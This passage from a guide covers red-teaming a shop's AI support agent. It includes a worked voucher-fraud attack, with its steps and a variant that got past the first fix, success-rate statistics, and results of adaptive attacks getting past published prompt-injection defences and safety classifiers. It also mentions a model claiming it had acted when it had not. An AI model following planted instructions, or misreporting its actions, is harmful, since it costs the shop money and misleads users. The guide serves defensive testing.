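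For the false returns policy, the testers should likewise edit the document in the ordinary way and wait for the search software to index it. If they paste the policy into the model's input, they learn how the model reacts but not whether the second employee's approval would have kept the policy out. They should also try a policy that matches customers' questions only loosely, because the search software sometimes returns an unexpected passage.

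The copy's log needs to give each email an identifier and attach it to every tool call that follows. Otherwise, the testers could obtain a voucher but be unable to show which of 500 emails produced it. Alerts from the copy should go to the person who handles real alerts, so the team can measure how long a response takes.

The outside costs come to £12,500. A thief with stolen mailboxes could take that much in about 26 days at £480 a day, and the shop's monthly check might not detect the theft any sooner. This suggests the budget is in proportion to the possible loss, though the test may find nothing and so may not be worth the money.

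### What people do better and what tools do better

Software can send thousands of attacks overnight, vary their wording and repeat them after each release, but people are better at noticing when two features that are harmless on their own become dangerous together. The three best-known free tools automate different parts of the testing.

| Tool | What it does | What the shop would have to add |
|---|---|---|
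| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Lets testers write programs that carry out attacks, including long conversations | A connection to the inbox, the objectives and a check of the payment log |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Sends a model large sets of known attacks and checks the responses for signs of success | A connection to the whole agent, so that the scan covers more than the bare model |
| Promptfoo | Generates attacks on an application and grades its responses, often as part of the release process | Examples that show the grader what counts as harm at the shop |

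Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) introduced PyRIT as a framework that works with any model or platform and helps red teams investigate new risks, so it suits people who already have an idea to try. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents garak as a vulnerability scanner, which better suits a team that wants a quick first look. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo all had new releases between September and October, and OpenAI now owns Promptfoo. Promptfoo's community edition is free for up to 10,000 attack attempts a month.

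Automated grading is a common weak point in red-team tests. In an example from Promptfoo, a user teaches the grader to fail the reply "I've booked your flight to Paris" and pass a refusal. But a model can write that it has booked a flight without booking one, or refuse in words after a tool has already acted. At the shop, the payment log shows what actually happened. The OWASP AI Exchange finds that checking downstream effects usually works better than scanning the model's text.

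When logs can't show whether an attack succeeded, someone has to read the responses. If a tool makes 2,000 attempts and flags 3% of them, reviewing the 60 flagged responses at five minutes each takes one person five hours. The team should also read a sample of the unflagged responses, since the tool may have missed successful attacks.

#### Presets based on the risk lists

Some tools can run or report tests by list entry. OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab*, a collection of practice systems and attack exercises, includes a garak scan that maps its results to the OWASP Top 10. The lab also has an exercise with ready-made prompts based on OWASP lists and ATLAS. These presets save time and stop a team from forgetting a class of attack.

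Presets work best for risks that are visible in a model's responses, such as prompt injection, misinformation and improper output handling. Supply chain problems and poisoned training data are harder to find by sending prompts, because a normal answer doesn't show where a component came from. A report that shows a pass for all ten entries may therefore have much more evidence for some than for others. The shop should also check which edition a preset follows, since the meaning of LLM03 has changed between editions.

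A general preset would also miss most of what makes the support agent vulnerable. It wouldn't include vouchers, guessable order numbers or repeated claims about lost parcels, so someone has to add these by hand.

OWASP warns that a model can pass most automated tests and still be insecure, and that a failed test doesn't always reveal a real weakness, because the test data may suit another kind of model. The shop could sensibly run a scanner on the first evening, have the testers spend the days on the six objectives, and use the tools overnight to produce variations of anything promising. Three of the five unnamed organisations whose methods the guide describes also combine automation with human oversight.

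### Lessons from 100 products

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The team advises testers to start with what a system can do and where people will use it. It also found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple methods such as rewording a request often work.

The team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking because a red team can find new harms, while a benchmark measures harms already defined. Automation helped the team test more widely, but people still had to supply specialist knowledge, understand users' cultures and judge whether a response was harmful. The team also concluded that harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure, and that securing an AI system is never finished.

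Language models add new risks and amplify old ones. In one of the team's cases, an AI video service used an outdated component, and a malicious file could make the service send requests inside its own network. A tester who only wrote prompts would have missed the flaw because it was in ordinary software.

Microsoft describes each weakness in terms of the system, the person involved, the techniques used, the underlying flaw and the impact. The person needn't be an attacker. At the shop, a genuine customer might mention two orders in one email and receive a refund for the wrong one. Testers who only pose as thieves are unlikely to try that, so the shop's support worker should supply some ordinary but confusing emails.

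These lessons come from Microsoft's experience alone, and the company didn't show that the products it tested went on to have fewer incidents than others. They are worth taking seriously mainly because Microsoft tested many different products. The 2026 competition involved far more attempts, but its contestants attacked models in simulated tasks, so it is a less useful guide to testing a finished product.

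### Choosing an internal team or a supplier

An internal team already knows the system and can test it after every change, but it may share the developers' assumptions, and its members may hesitate to embarrass a colleague. An outside team brings experience from other systems but needs time to learn this system, and the organisation has to trust it with sensitive information. The shop has one security engineer and no red team, so it hires two testers and has its support worker join them.

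Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, lists experts on the AI system and the manager responsible for its development among the participants in a red-team exercise. It also treats tests before and after release separately. The shop could hire outsiders to test its system every year and at any major redesign, and let its own developers rerun the successful attacks between those tests.

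OWASP published criteria for evaluating suppliers and tools in February 2026. The criteria cover simple systems, such as chatbots, and advanced ones, such as agents that call tools. The table lists questions the shop could ask, based on the main points as reported in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

| Question | Encouraging answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
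| What will you design for our agent? | Attacks on vouchers and order records, based on the threat model | A stock library of attack prompts presented as original work |
| Do you test actions as well as replies? | Checks of tool calls and payments | Scores based only on the model's text |
| Can we reproduce your results? | Logs that let developers replay every step | A severity score that nobody can explain |
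| Who confirms serious findings? | An experienced person | A promise of one-click testing or complete coverage |
| Who will receive our data? | A stated deletion date and a list of outside model providers | A general assurance that the data is safe |

The criteria work well for screening out weak suppliers, but usd raises three objections. Their division of systems into simple and advanced is too coarse, because even a basic chatbot may reach sensitive data or trigger actions. The criteria also put too much emphasis on automated tools, and they focus on AI, although many flaws lie in the surrounding websites, accounts and servers.

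usd sells the human-led testing that it recommends, so its view of tools is unsurprising. Its last objection has independent support in Microsoft's video case, and the OWASP AI Exchange also recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional security testing. The shop's plan includes a web specialist partly for this reason.

If two suppliers give equally good answers, the shop could pay each to spend a day testing a copy of the agent in which the developers have restored the old voucher flaw. One day is a small sample, but a supplier that spends it trying to get rude replies and never asks for a voucher is probably the wrong choice.

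### What a usable finding contains

On the third day, the testers get access to the code. One of them notices that the refund tool checks whether the order's owner has logged in during the past 30 minutes, but not whether the person writing to the agent is that owner. A stranger who quotes the order number within 30 minutes of the owner's login can therefore pass the check, and the agent emails them the voucher.

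The tool meets the written requirement. The reviewer had confirmed that a request for customer B's order failed when only customer A was logged in, but nobody had tried a stranger's request for customer A's order. If one recent order in 100 has an owner who logged in during the past half-hour, 300 guesses would produce about three vouchers, worth £120 in total. The testers could record the finding as follows.

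| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger can claim a voucher while the order's owner is logged in |
| Objective | Cause a refund to an account the customer does not own |
| Version | The agent's release number, the model version and the date |
| Attacker | Anyone with an email account |
| Steps | Log in as a test customer, then request a voucher for that customer's order from an unrelated address |
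| Evidence | The email, tool call and voucher record, linked by one identifier |
| Repeats | Worked in 8 of 10 attempts; in the other two, the model asked for more information and didn't call the tool |
| Harm | Up to £480 a day under the voucher cap |
| Cause | The tool checks the owner's login but not the sender's identity |
| Remedy | Tie the proof of identity to the conversation, and send vouchers only to the registered address |
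| Detection | Alert staff when a voucher goes to an address that isn't on the order |
| Not tested | Whether the same flaw affects replies that contain order details |
| List entry | LLM03:2026, ASI03 |

OWASP asks for a red-team report to include the test case, the evidence, an impact assessment and a specific recommendation. The OWASP AI Exchange adds the attack's steps and its success rate, because a model may behave differently each time. The draft NeuralTrust describes also includes a way to detect each confirmed attack, so the organisation can set up an alert as well as fix the weakness.

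A weak report might describe the same problem in one line: "LLM01, high: the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection; strengthen guardrails." The developers would then probably add a filter for planted instructions, which would not stop the attack because the stranger's email contains none.

### Is red-teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined industry exercises and a large body of research and found that the exercises often had a vague purpose. The exercises also varied in what people tested, who took part, what resources they had and what they did with the results. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, but argue that offering it as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them.

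The shop could hire a supplier to scan the language model on its own for two days and learn that the model resisted 98% of the attacks. It could then truthfully announce that an independent red team had tested its AI, even though nobody had tried to obtain a refund.

Even a well-intentioned test can mislead if it is badly designed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank testing its security. Testers may need lockpicks to test the building, but carrying them would look suspicious if they were trying to deceive the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the testers may miss weaknesses and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

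A defined scope and honest disclosure answer much of this criticism. Feffer and colleagues themselves propose questions to settle about an exercise, and the shop's plan covers many of the same points, including what the testers attacked, with what access and for how long. The report should also name whatever the testers left out, since the OWASP AI Exchange states that "coverage gaps are findings". If they never sent an image as an attachment, the report should list attacks through images as untested.

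Disclosing a test's scope does not stop an organisation from choosing a convenient one. The head of customer service, for example, might leave out the approval test to avoid a bad result. The risk manager should therefore compare the plan with the threat model and ask for a written reason for every missing threat. The shop may have to delay publishing the full report until developers have fixed the flaws. Until then, it can show the complete report to its auditor and give customers a summary of the scope and the number of open findings.

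The shop should also decide before the test how it will respond to a bad result. For example, the head of customer service could agree in writing that if the testers obtain a single voucher they aren't entitled to, the agent will stop issuing vouchers until the repair passes a retest. Under that rule, the shop would respond to the third day's finding by switching off vouchers that afternoon.

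## Measuring red-team results, fixing and retesting

The voucher attack that the shop's testers found on the third day worked in 8 of 10 attempts. A language model can respond differently to the same email each time, so an attack may fail once and then succeed. Developers need to know how often the attack works before they repair the refund tool, because otherwise they could mistake a few chance failures of the attack for a successful repair.

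### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in which contestants could try an attack in a chat and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Successes made up 3.2% of the chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The observed rate, p = s ÷ n, is also only an estimate of the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that copes well with small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

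(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 6 | 50 | 12% | 6% to 24% |
| 2 | 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
| 60 | 500 | 12% | 9% to 15% |

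Small tests make it hard to tell whether a fix worked. Suppose the developers add a filter and successful attacks fall from 6 in 50 to 2 in 50. Even if the filter did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in four.

An attack that fails every time in testing may still have a success rate above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. With no successes in 50 attempts, the bound is about 6%, and with none in 300 it is about 1%.

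A 1% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. As with the email filter, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that withstood 300 test emails could still have a 1% failure rate, which would make it more likely than not to fail within the next 100.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

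These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real results often differ. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Under the formulas' assumptions, the chance within 200 attempts would have been almost exactly 100%. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some situations and succeeded quickly in others.

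Results that Anthropic published in July 2026 for a later model, Claude Opus 5, show the same clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, so the success rate there was about 7.5%. If they had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about nine scenarios.

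The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its testers write five emails and send each one ten times, and all six successes come from one email. The interval of 6% to 24% is calculated as if these were 50 separate pieces of evidence, but the exercise is closer to a test of five wordings. Counting one successful wording out of five gives an interval of 4% to 62%. To learn how the agent handles different attacks, the testers should write more emails and repeat each one fewer times.

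Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants had found a method that worked and reused it. Their overall success rate for attacks on agents that use tools has a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it doesn't account for the disproportionate influence of a few skilled contestants.

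A red-team report should therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In that competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants had at least one success in 13 of 37 scenarios.

### How an automated judge distorts the count

Large tests produce more responses than people can read, so testers often have another model judge which attacks succeeded. When real successes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but also flags 5% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, it would correctly flag about 9 successes and wrongly flag about 50 failures.

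| | Flagged as success | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real failures | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 flagged cases, or about 15%, are real. The reported success rate would be 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If a fix then stopped every attack, the reported rate would still be 5%, so the developers might conclude that their work had made little difference.

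A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

where f is the share of failures that the judge flags and c the share of successes it catches. With the figures above, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. However, if f were really 5.5%, the estimate would drop to about 0.4%. This is another reason for people to review the flagged cases and a sample of the rest.

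A panel of judges can also reduce scoring errors. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content that its maker forbids. Three judge models rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If each judge wrongly counted 5% of failed attempts as successes, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would wrongly count only 0.7%. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes, and rechecking only apparent successes can't find real ones that the first check missed.

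An automated attacker that uses a judge's scores as feedback may also learn to fool the judge instead of the target. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that automated judges can be manipulated in this way, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The shop can use its payment log to check refunds, but people still need to read replies that may contain misleading advice.

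### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons between attack success rates are meaningless. They say the rates must estimate comparable quantities and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. What each rate estimates depends on the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under and the definition of success. Red-team reports often make a mistake similar to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. For example, a tester who draws many responses and scores only the most harmful one will usually report a higher rate than a tester who draws one, even with the same model and attack.

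Precise measurement doesn't make up for a poor definition of what counts as unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The shop could also measure precisely how often its agent uses the word "refund" without learning anything about stolen vouchers.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed attack set takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing releases of the same system. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can study a defence and change tactics.

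Nasr and colleagues tested this difference on 12 published defences. Some changed the wording of the prompt, some trained the model to resist attacks, some filtered inputs or outputs, and some used a check hidden from the attacker. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. The new tests used attackers that repeatedly tried an approach, scored the result and improved it, and a competition with more than 500 people. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

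For example, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences based on prompt wording, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

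Unlike a thief emailing the shop, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. But human contestants broke every defence they faced, even with limited information and feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Against a defence that ran the model twice and compared its actions, success rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked. This supports the shop's decision to give its testers the design documents.

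All 12 defences depended in some way on how a model behaves under attack, so the results provide little evidence about a refund tool that checks ownership in ordinary code. To defeat that check, attackers have to find a flaw in the code or a way around it.

### Public competitions and current models

The largest public test of agents took place in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated workplaces. They tried to make the agents leak private information, take forbidden actions or break other rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including some against every model.

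Indirect attacks, planted in outside data, were much more effective than direct attacks typed into the chat, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were further apart, at 36.8% and 4.2%. The overall average was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The paper's rates are based on user sessions, so it isn't safe to compare them with the per-chat rates from the 2026 competition.

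The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. Attackers could make most models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the situations tested with one query, and in close to 100% with ten. These figures apply to attackers who already have attacks that worked elsewhere, which is realistic because people share them. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

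Newer models do much better against collected attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions. An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since some of the other companies' models may have had additional safeguards, while Anthropic's had its standard ones.

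Gray Swan also tested the models with Shade, an automated attacker that improves with training. It ran 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, first with an older version of Shade and then with a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes are an extra safeguard that checks the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

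| Model, with extended reasoning | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but it was the least resistant of the four models against the stronger one. A buyer who relied on the first result would have known only how the models performed against that particular attacker. The probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, but at least one attack in 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario. This is a strong argument for limiting what an agent can do, as well as how often it follows untrusted instructions.

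Anthropic regards these tests as much harsher than real conditions. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker doesn't usually know the target so well and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair objection to the absolute rates, but the large difference between the two attackers remains.

The results also depend on the whole service, including parts that customers may not notice. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test of Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came from Opus 4.8's answers, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An organisation that tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed the weakness.

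Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, about two months later. A newer model may still be vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

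### From a finding to a decision

The shop's eight successes in ten attempts leave a wide interval for the success rate, from 49% to 94%, but a more precise figure wouldn't change the decision. A thief who made 300 guesses a day would receive between one and three vouchers anywhere in that range. The testers can therefore stop measuring, and the developers can start the repair.

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests judging an agent's weaknesses by how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. The voucher attack lasts only as long as the email thread and affects no other agent. But the agent sends the voucher without approval, and the shop can't recover the money once someone has spent the voucher.

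The OWASP AI Exchange treats a test as failed if the organisation can't accept the harm given how likely the attack is. It tells testers to assume that attackers know the attack, so the attack is likely wherever they can write to the system directly. If the attack triggers an alert, a quick response may make the risk acceptable. The shop had no alert for vouchers sent to unfamiliar addresses, so the voucher test fails.

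Because model behaviour varies, OWASP recommends statistical thresholds instead of a simple pass or fail. Such thresholds suit minor problems. For example, the shop might accept an agent that gives an unhelpful answer to up to 2% of test emails. If an attack steals a refund or leaks an address, one confirmed success should be enough to require a decision, since the OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing serious outcomes because they are rare. The attack's success rate then helps the team decide how urgently to act.

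### Repairing the cause

The developers next trace the attack and look for every point where the system could have stopped it.

| Where | Possible repair | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tell it to question unfamiliar senders, or change to a more resistant model | Fewer successes, with no guarantee |
| Refund tool | Accept proof of identity only within the conversation where the customer gave it | Blocks the attack that the testers found |
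| Voucher delivery | Send vouchers only to the customer's registered address | Leaves a thief with nothing unless they also control the mailbox |
| Monitoring | Alert staff to unusual voucher requests | Shortens any fraud that gets through |

The developers should start by fixing the refund tool, because the underlying fault is there. The shop can edit the model's system prompt in a minute, but that wouldn't fix the tool.

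Suppliers that train their own models can work on both the model and the system around it. Anthropic tested one automated attacker against several models in its browser extension. The attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the system around it. Each rate is based on at least 2,200 attempts, too many for chance to explain the drop from 7.6% to 1.4%.

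In Anthropic's July browser tests, its strongest safeguards stopped all ten attempts against Opus 5 in each of 129 scenarios. Counting each attempt separately gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/1,290, or about 0.2%. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count scenarios, which gives 3/129, or 2.3%. Both are good results, but the second better indicates how the safeguards might perform on a new website.

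### Retesting with new variants

A retest should begin by running the original attack on the old version. If the attack no longer works there, something in the test has changed, and its failure on the repaired version would not show that the fix worked. The testers then try the attack on the repaired version, followed by variants that aim for the same harm in other ways.

The shop's developers first tie the customer's login to the conversation, which the software identifies by a ticket number in the subject line. The original attack now fails in all 50 attempts. One tester then tries adding a second person to an existing conversation. In 3 of 20 attempts, that person, writing from another address, can use the customer's login and receive a voucher. A team that had only repeated the original attack would have closed the finding and switched vouchers back on.

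The developers make two more changes. The refund tool now checks the sender as well as the conversation, and vouchers go only to the registered address. The testers repeat the original attack and 15 variants, with the following results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original attack by email | 0 vouchers in 50 attempts |
| 15 variants, 20 emails each | 0 vouchers in 300 attempts |
| Direct calls to the refund tool, without the model | All 200 unauthorised requests refused |
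| Genuine customers | 18 of 20 received their vouchers |

The 300 emails give an upper bound of 1% on the attack's success rate per attempt, but the bound rises to 20% if each of the 15 variants counts as a single test. The direct calls are more convincing, because ordinary code should refuse the same request every time. The developers should also read the changed code, since 200 calls can't cover every combination of customer, order and login.

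The two genuine customers who didn't receive vouchers had changed their email addresses. Staff now handle such requests by hand, which takes perhaps ten minutes each. If the testers hadn't included genuine requests, the shop would have learned about this problem from customer complaints.

### Keeping old attacks and knowing when to retest

The developers add the voucher attack, and the variant that got past the first fix, to a regression set, a collection of earlier attacks that they rerun before each release. For each attack, they store the starting data, the model version and the condition for success, so that a later developer can reproduce it.

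Rerunning each attack once isn't enough to tell whether it still works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun has a 50% chance of missing it. Five reruns reduce that chance to about 3%.

Regression sets also become less useful as systems improve. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the attacks collected in the 2025 competition because its models had resisted nearly all of them for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished one model from the next. A regression set can show that an old weakness has returned, but it is less likely to reveal a new one. The shop should add some new attacks to each retest, especially after a significant change.

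| Change | Why earlier results may no longer hold | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The model may respond differently to the same text | The full regression set, several times, and new attacks |
| Tool | The agent may have a new way to pay or send data | Direct calls to the tool, and attacks that combine it with existing tools |
| Permission | A familiar attack may do more harm | The new limits, and the severity of open findings |
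| Data source | New people may be able to put text in front of the model | Planted text that arrives through that source |
| List edition | The new edition may describe attacks that nobody has tried | Any gaps between the changed entries and the threat model |

The shop needs to test new tools and permissions before release, because they can allow a failure that would otherwise produce only an annoying reply to trigger a payment. It doesn't have to repeat every test when a new edition of the list comes out.

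Some changes happen without an announcement. Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier tests after a default setting changed. Tests meant to run without extended reasoning had used it because nobody had switched it off. The shop can reduce this risk by recording every setting and running a small set of old attacks each week, even when it hasn't changed anything. If attacks that had failed for months start to work, the developers should ask the supplier what changed.

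### Accepting what remains

The repair doesn't stop a thief who controls a customer's mailbox. In the last two days of the test, the testers used such a mailbox to claim vouchers. An alert reached staff, who stopped the claims the next day. A similar fraud could cost up to £480 a day, or £960 over two days.

The shop could require a person to approve every voucher, but the head of customer service decides that this would delay too many genuine customers. As the system's owner, the head of customer service accepts the residual risk in writing.

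| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A stranger can claim a voucher while the order's owner is logged in |
| Status | Closed after the second repair passed its retest; vouchers switched back on |
| Versions tested | Agent release, model version and settings |
| Remaining risk | Someone who controls a customer's mailbox can still claim vouchers |
| Largest expected loss | £960 before staff respond |
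| Conditions | The daily cap and the alert both keep working |
| Accepted by | Head of customer service, with name and date |
| Review | In six months, or after any change that requires a retest |

The owner, not the security engineer, should sign the risk acceptance, because the owner controls the budget and answers for the loss. The engineer can explain the attack and check the estimate. The risk manager keeps a copy of the signed acceptance in the risk register, where other managers can see how many such risks the shop has accepted.

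The OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to leave attacks out of the test if they would accept the risk, but to save those attacks in case circumstances or the organisation's risk tolerance change. The shop should save its mailbox attack for the same reason. If a manager raises the voucher cap to £2,000 a day for a Christmas promotion, the possible loss over two days rises to £4,000, and the head of customer service has to decide again, before the promotion starts, whether to accept the risk.

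## What laws, standards and customers require

No organisation has to follow an OWASP list, but others can still make the shop do much of the same work. Legislators impose duties, standards bodies publish requirements that buyers copy into contracts, and large customers send questionnaires. Whether a security engineer gets the time and money for a threat model often depends on these demands.

Data protection law applies to the shop whether or not it uses AI. In the UK and the EU, an organisation must secure the personal data it holds and regularly test whether its security measures work. The shop would therefore have to deal with the threat of leaked addresses even if no list of AI risks existed.

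### The European standard and the UK code behind it

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. The code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ETSI, a European standards body, based a specification on the code in April 2025. It then turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025.

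ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. National adoption makes the standard easier to cite in contracts across Europe but doesn't make it law. EVS's Estonian edition (2025) lists no directive or regulation as its basis, so meeting the standard doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

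OWASP's volunteers influenced both documents. The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, then a co-leader of the LLM Top 10, to write the implementation guide, according to the government's web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). ETSI lists OWASP's AI Exchange as a reference for ten of the 13 principles, although an organisation can meet the standard without reading the Exchange.

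Both documents distinguish developers, who create or adapt an AI model or system, from system operators, who deploy one. The shop is both, because it built and runs its support agent. A company that buys a finished agent is normally only an operator. The table shows what four of the principles require of each role.

| Principle | Developers | System operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | Train staff in AI security according to their roles, and teach programmers secure design for AI | Train staff in AI security according to their roles |
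| 3. Threats and risks | Analyse threats, and tell operators about any they can't resolve | Analyse threats to their own deployment, apply controls and warn users about unresolved threats |
| 5. Assets | Keep a full inventory, including how the parts connect | The same |
| 9. Testing | Put every system through a security assessment before release | Test before deployment, with the developer's support |

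Because awareness, threat evaluation and testing are separate principles, an organisation can't use its training records as evidence that it has examined a system. ETSI also requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. The support agent's original account, which could refund any order, would not have met that requirement.

Other requirements are less demanding. The provision on threat modelling gives three attacks as examples: data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). Indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction. A team that treated the three examples as a checklist would miss all six threats in the shop's threat model. ETSI doesn't require a red team and only recommends independent testers, so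 a developer could argue that one evening with an automated scanner counts as a security assessment.

It is also not obvious how to prove conformity. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, its companion document on assessment, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A buyer who reads that a product "conforms to EN 304 223" should ask who assessed it and how.

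### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is law, and its current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the AI system's output in the EU. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses one in its work. A British shop whose AI agent answers customers in France is therefore probably both a provider and a deployer.

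Three of the Act's duties overlap with the stages that lead from a risk list to red-team testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, weakened the AI literacy duty and postponed the cybersecurity duty.

| Duty | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
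| Make high-risk systems secure | Providers of those systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Test the most capable general-purpose models against attack | Providers of those models | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |

#### AI literacy

The Act originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union said it relaxed the duty because the stricter version had burdened smaller companies in particular. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

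AI literacy includes awareness of AI's risks, but the Act doesn't mention prompt injection or any other entry on the OWASP lists. The shop could probably comply with a general course on using chatbots. A session on the support agent's permissions would be more useful, and a record of it would also be evidence of compliance.

#### Cybersecurity of high-risk systems

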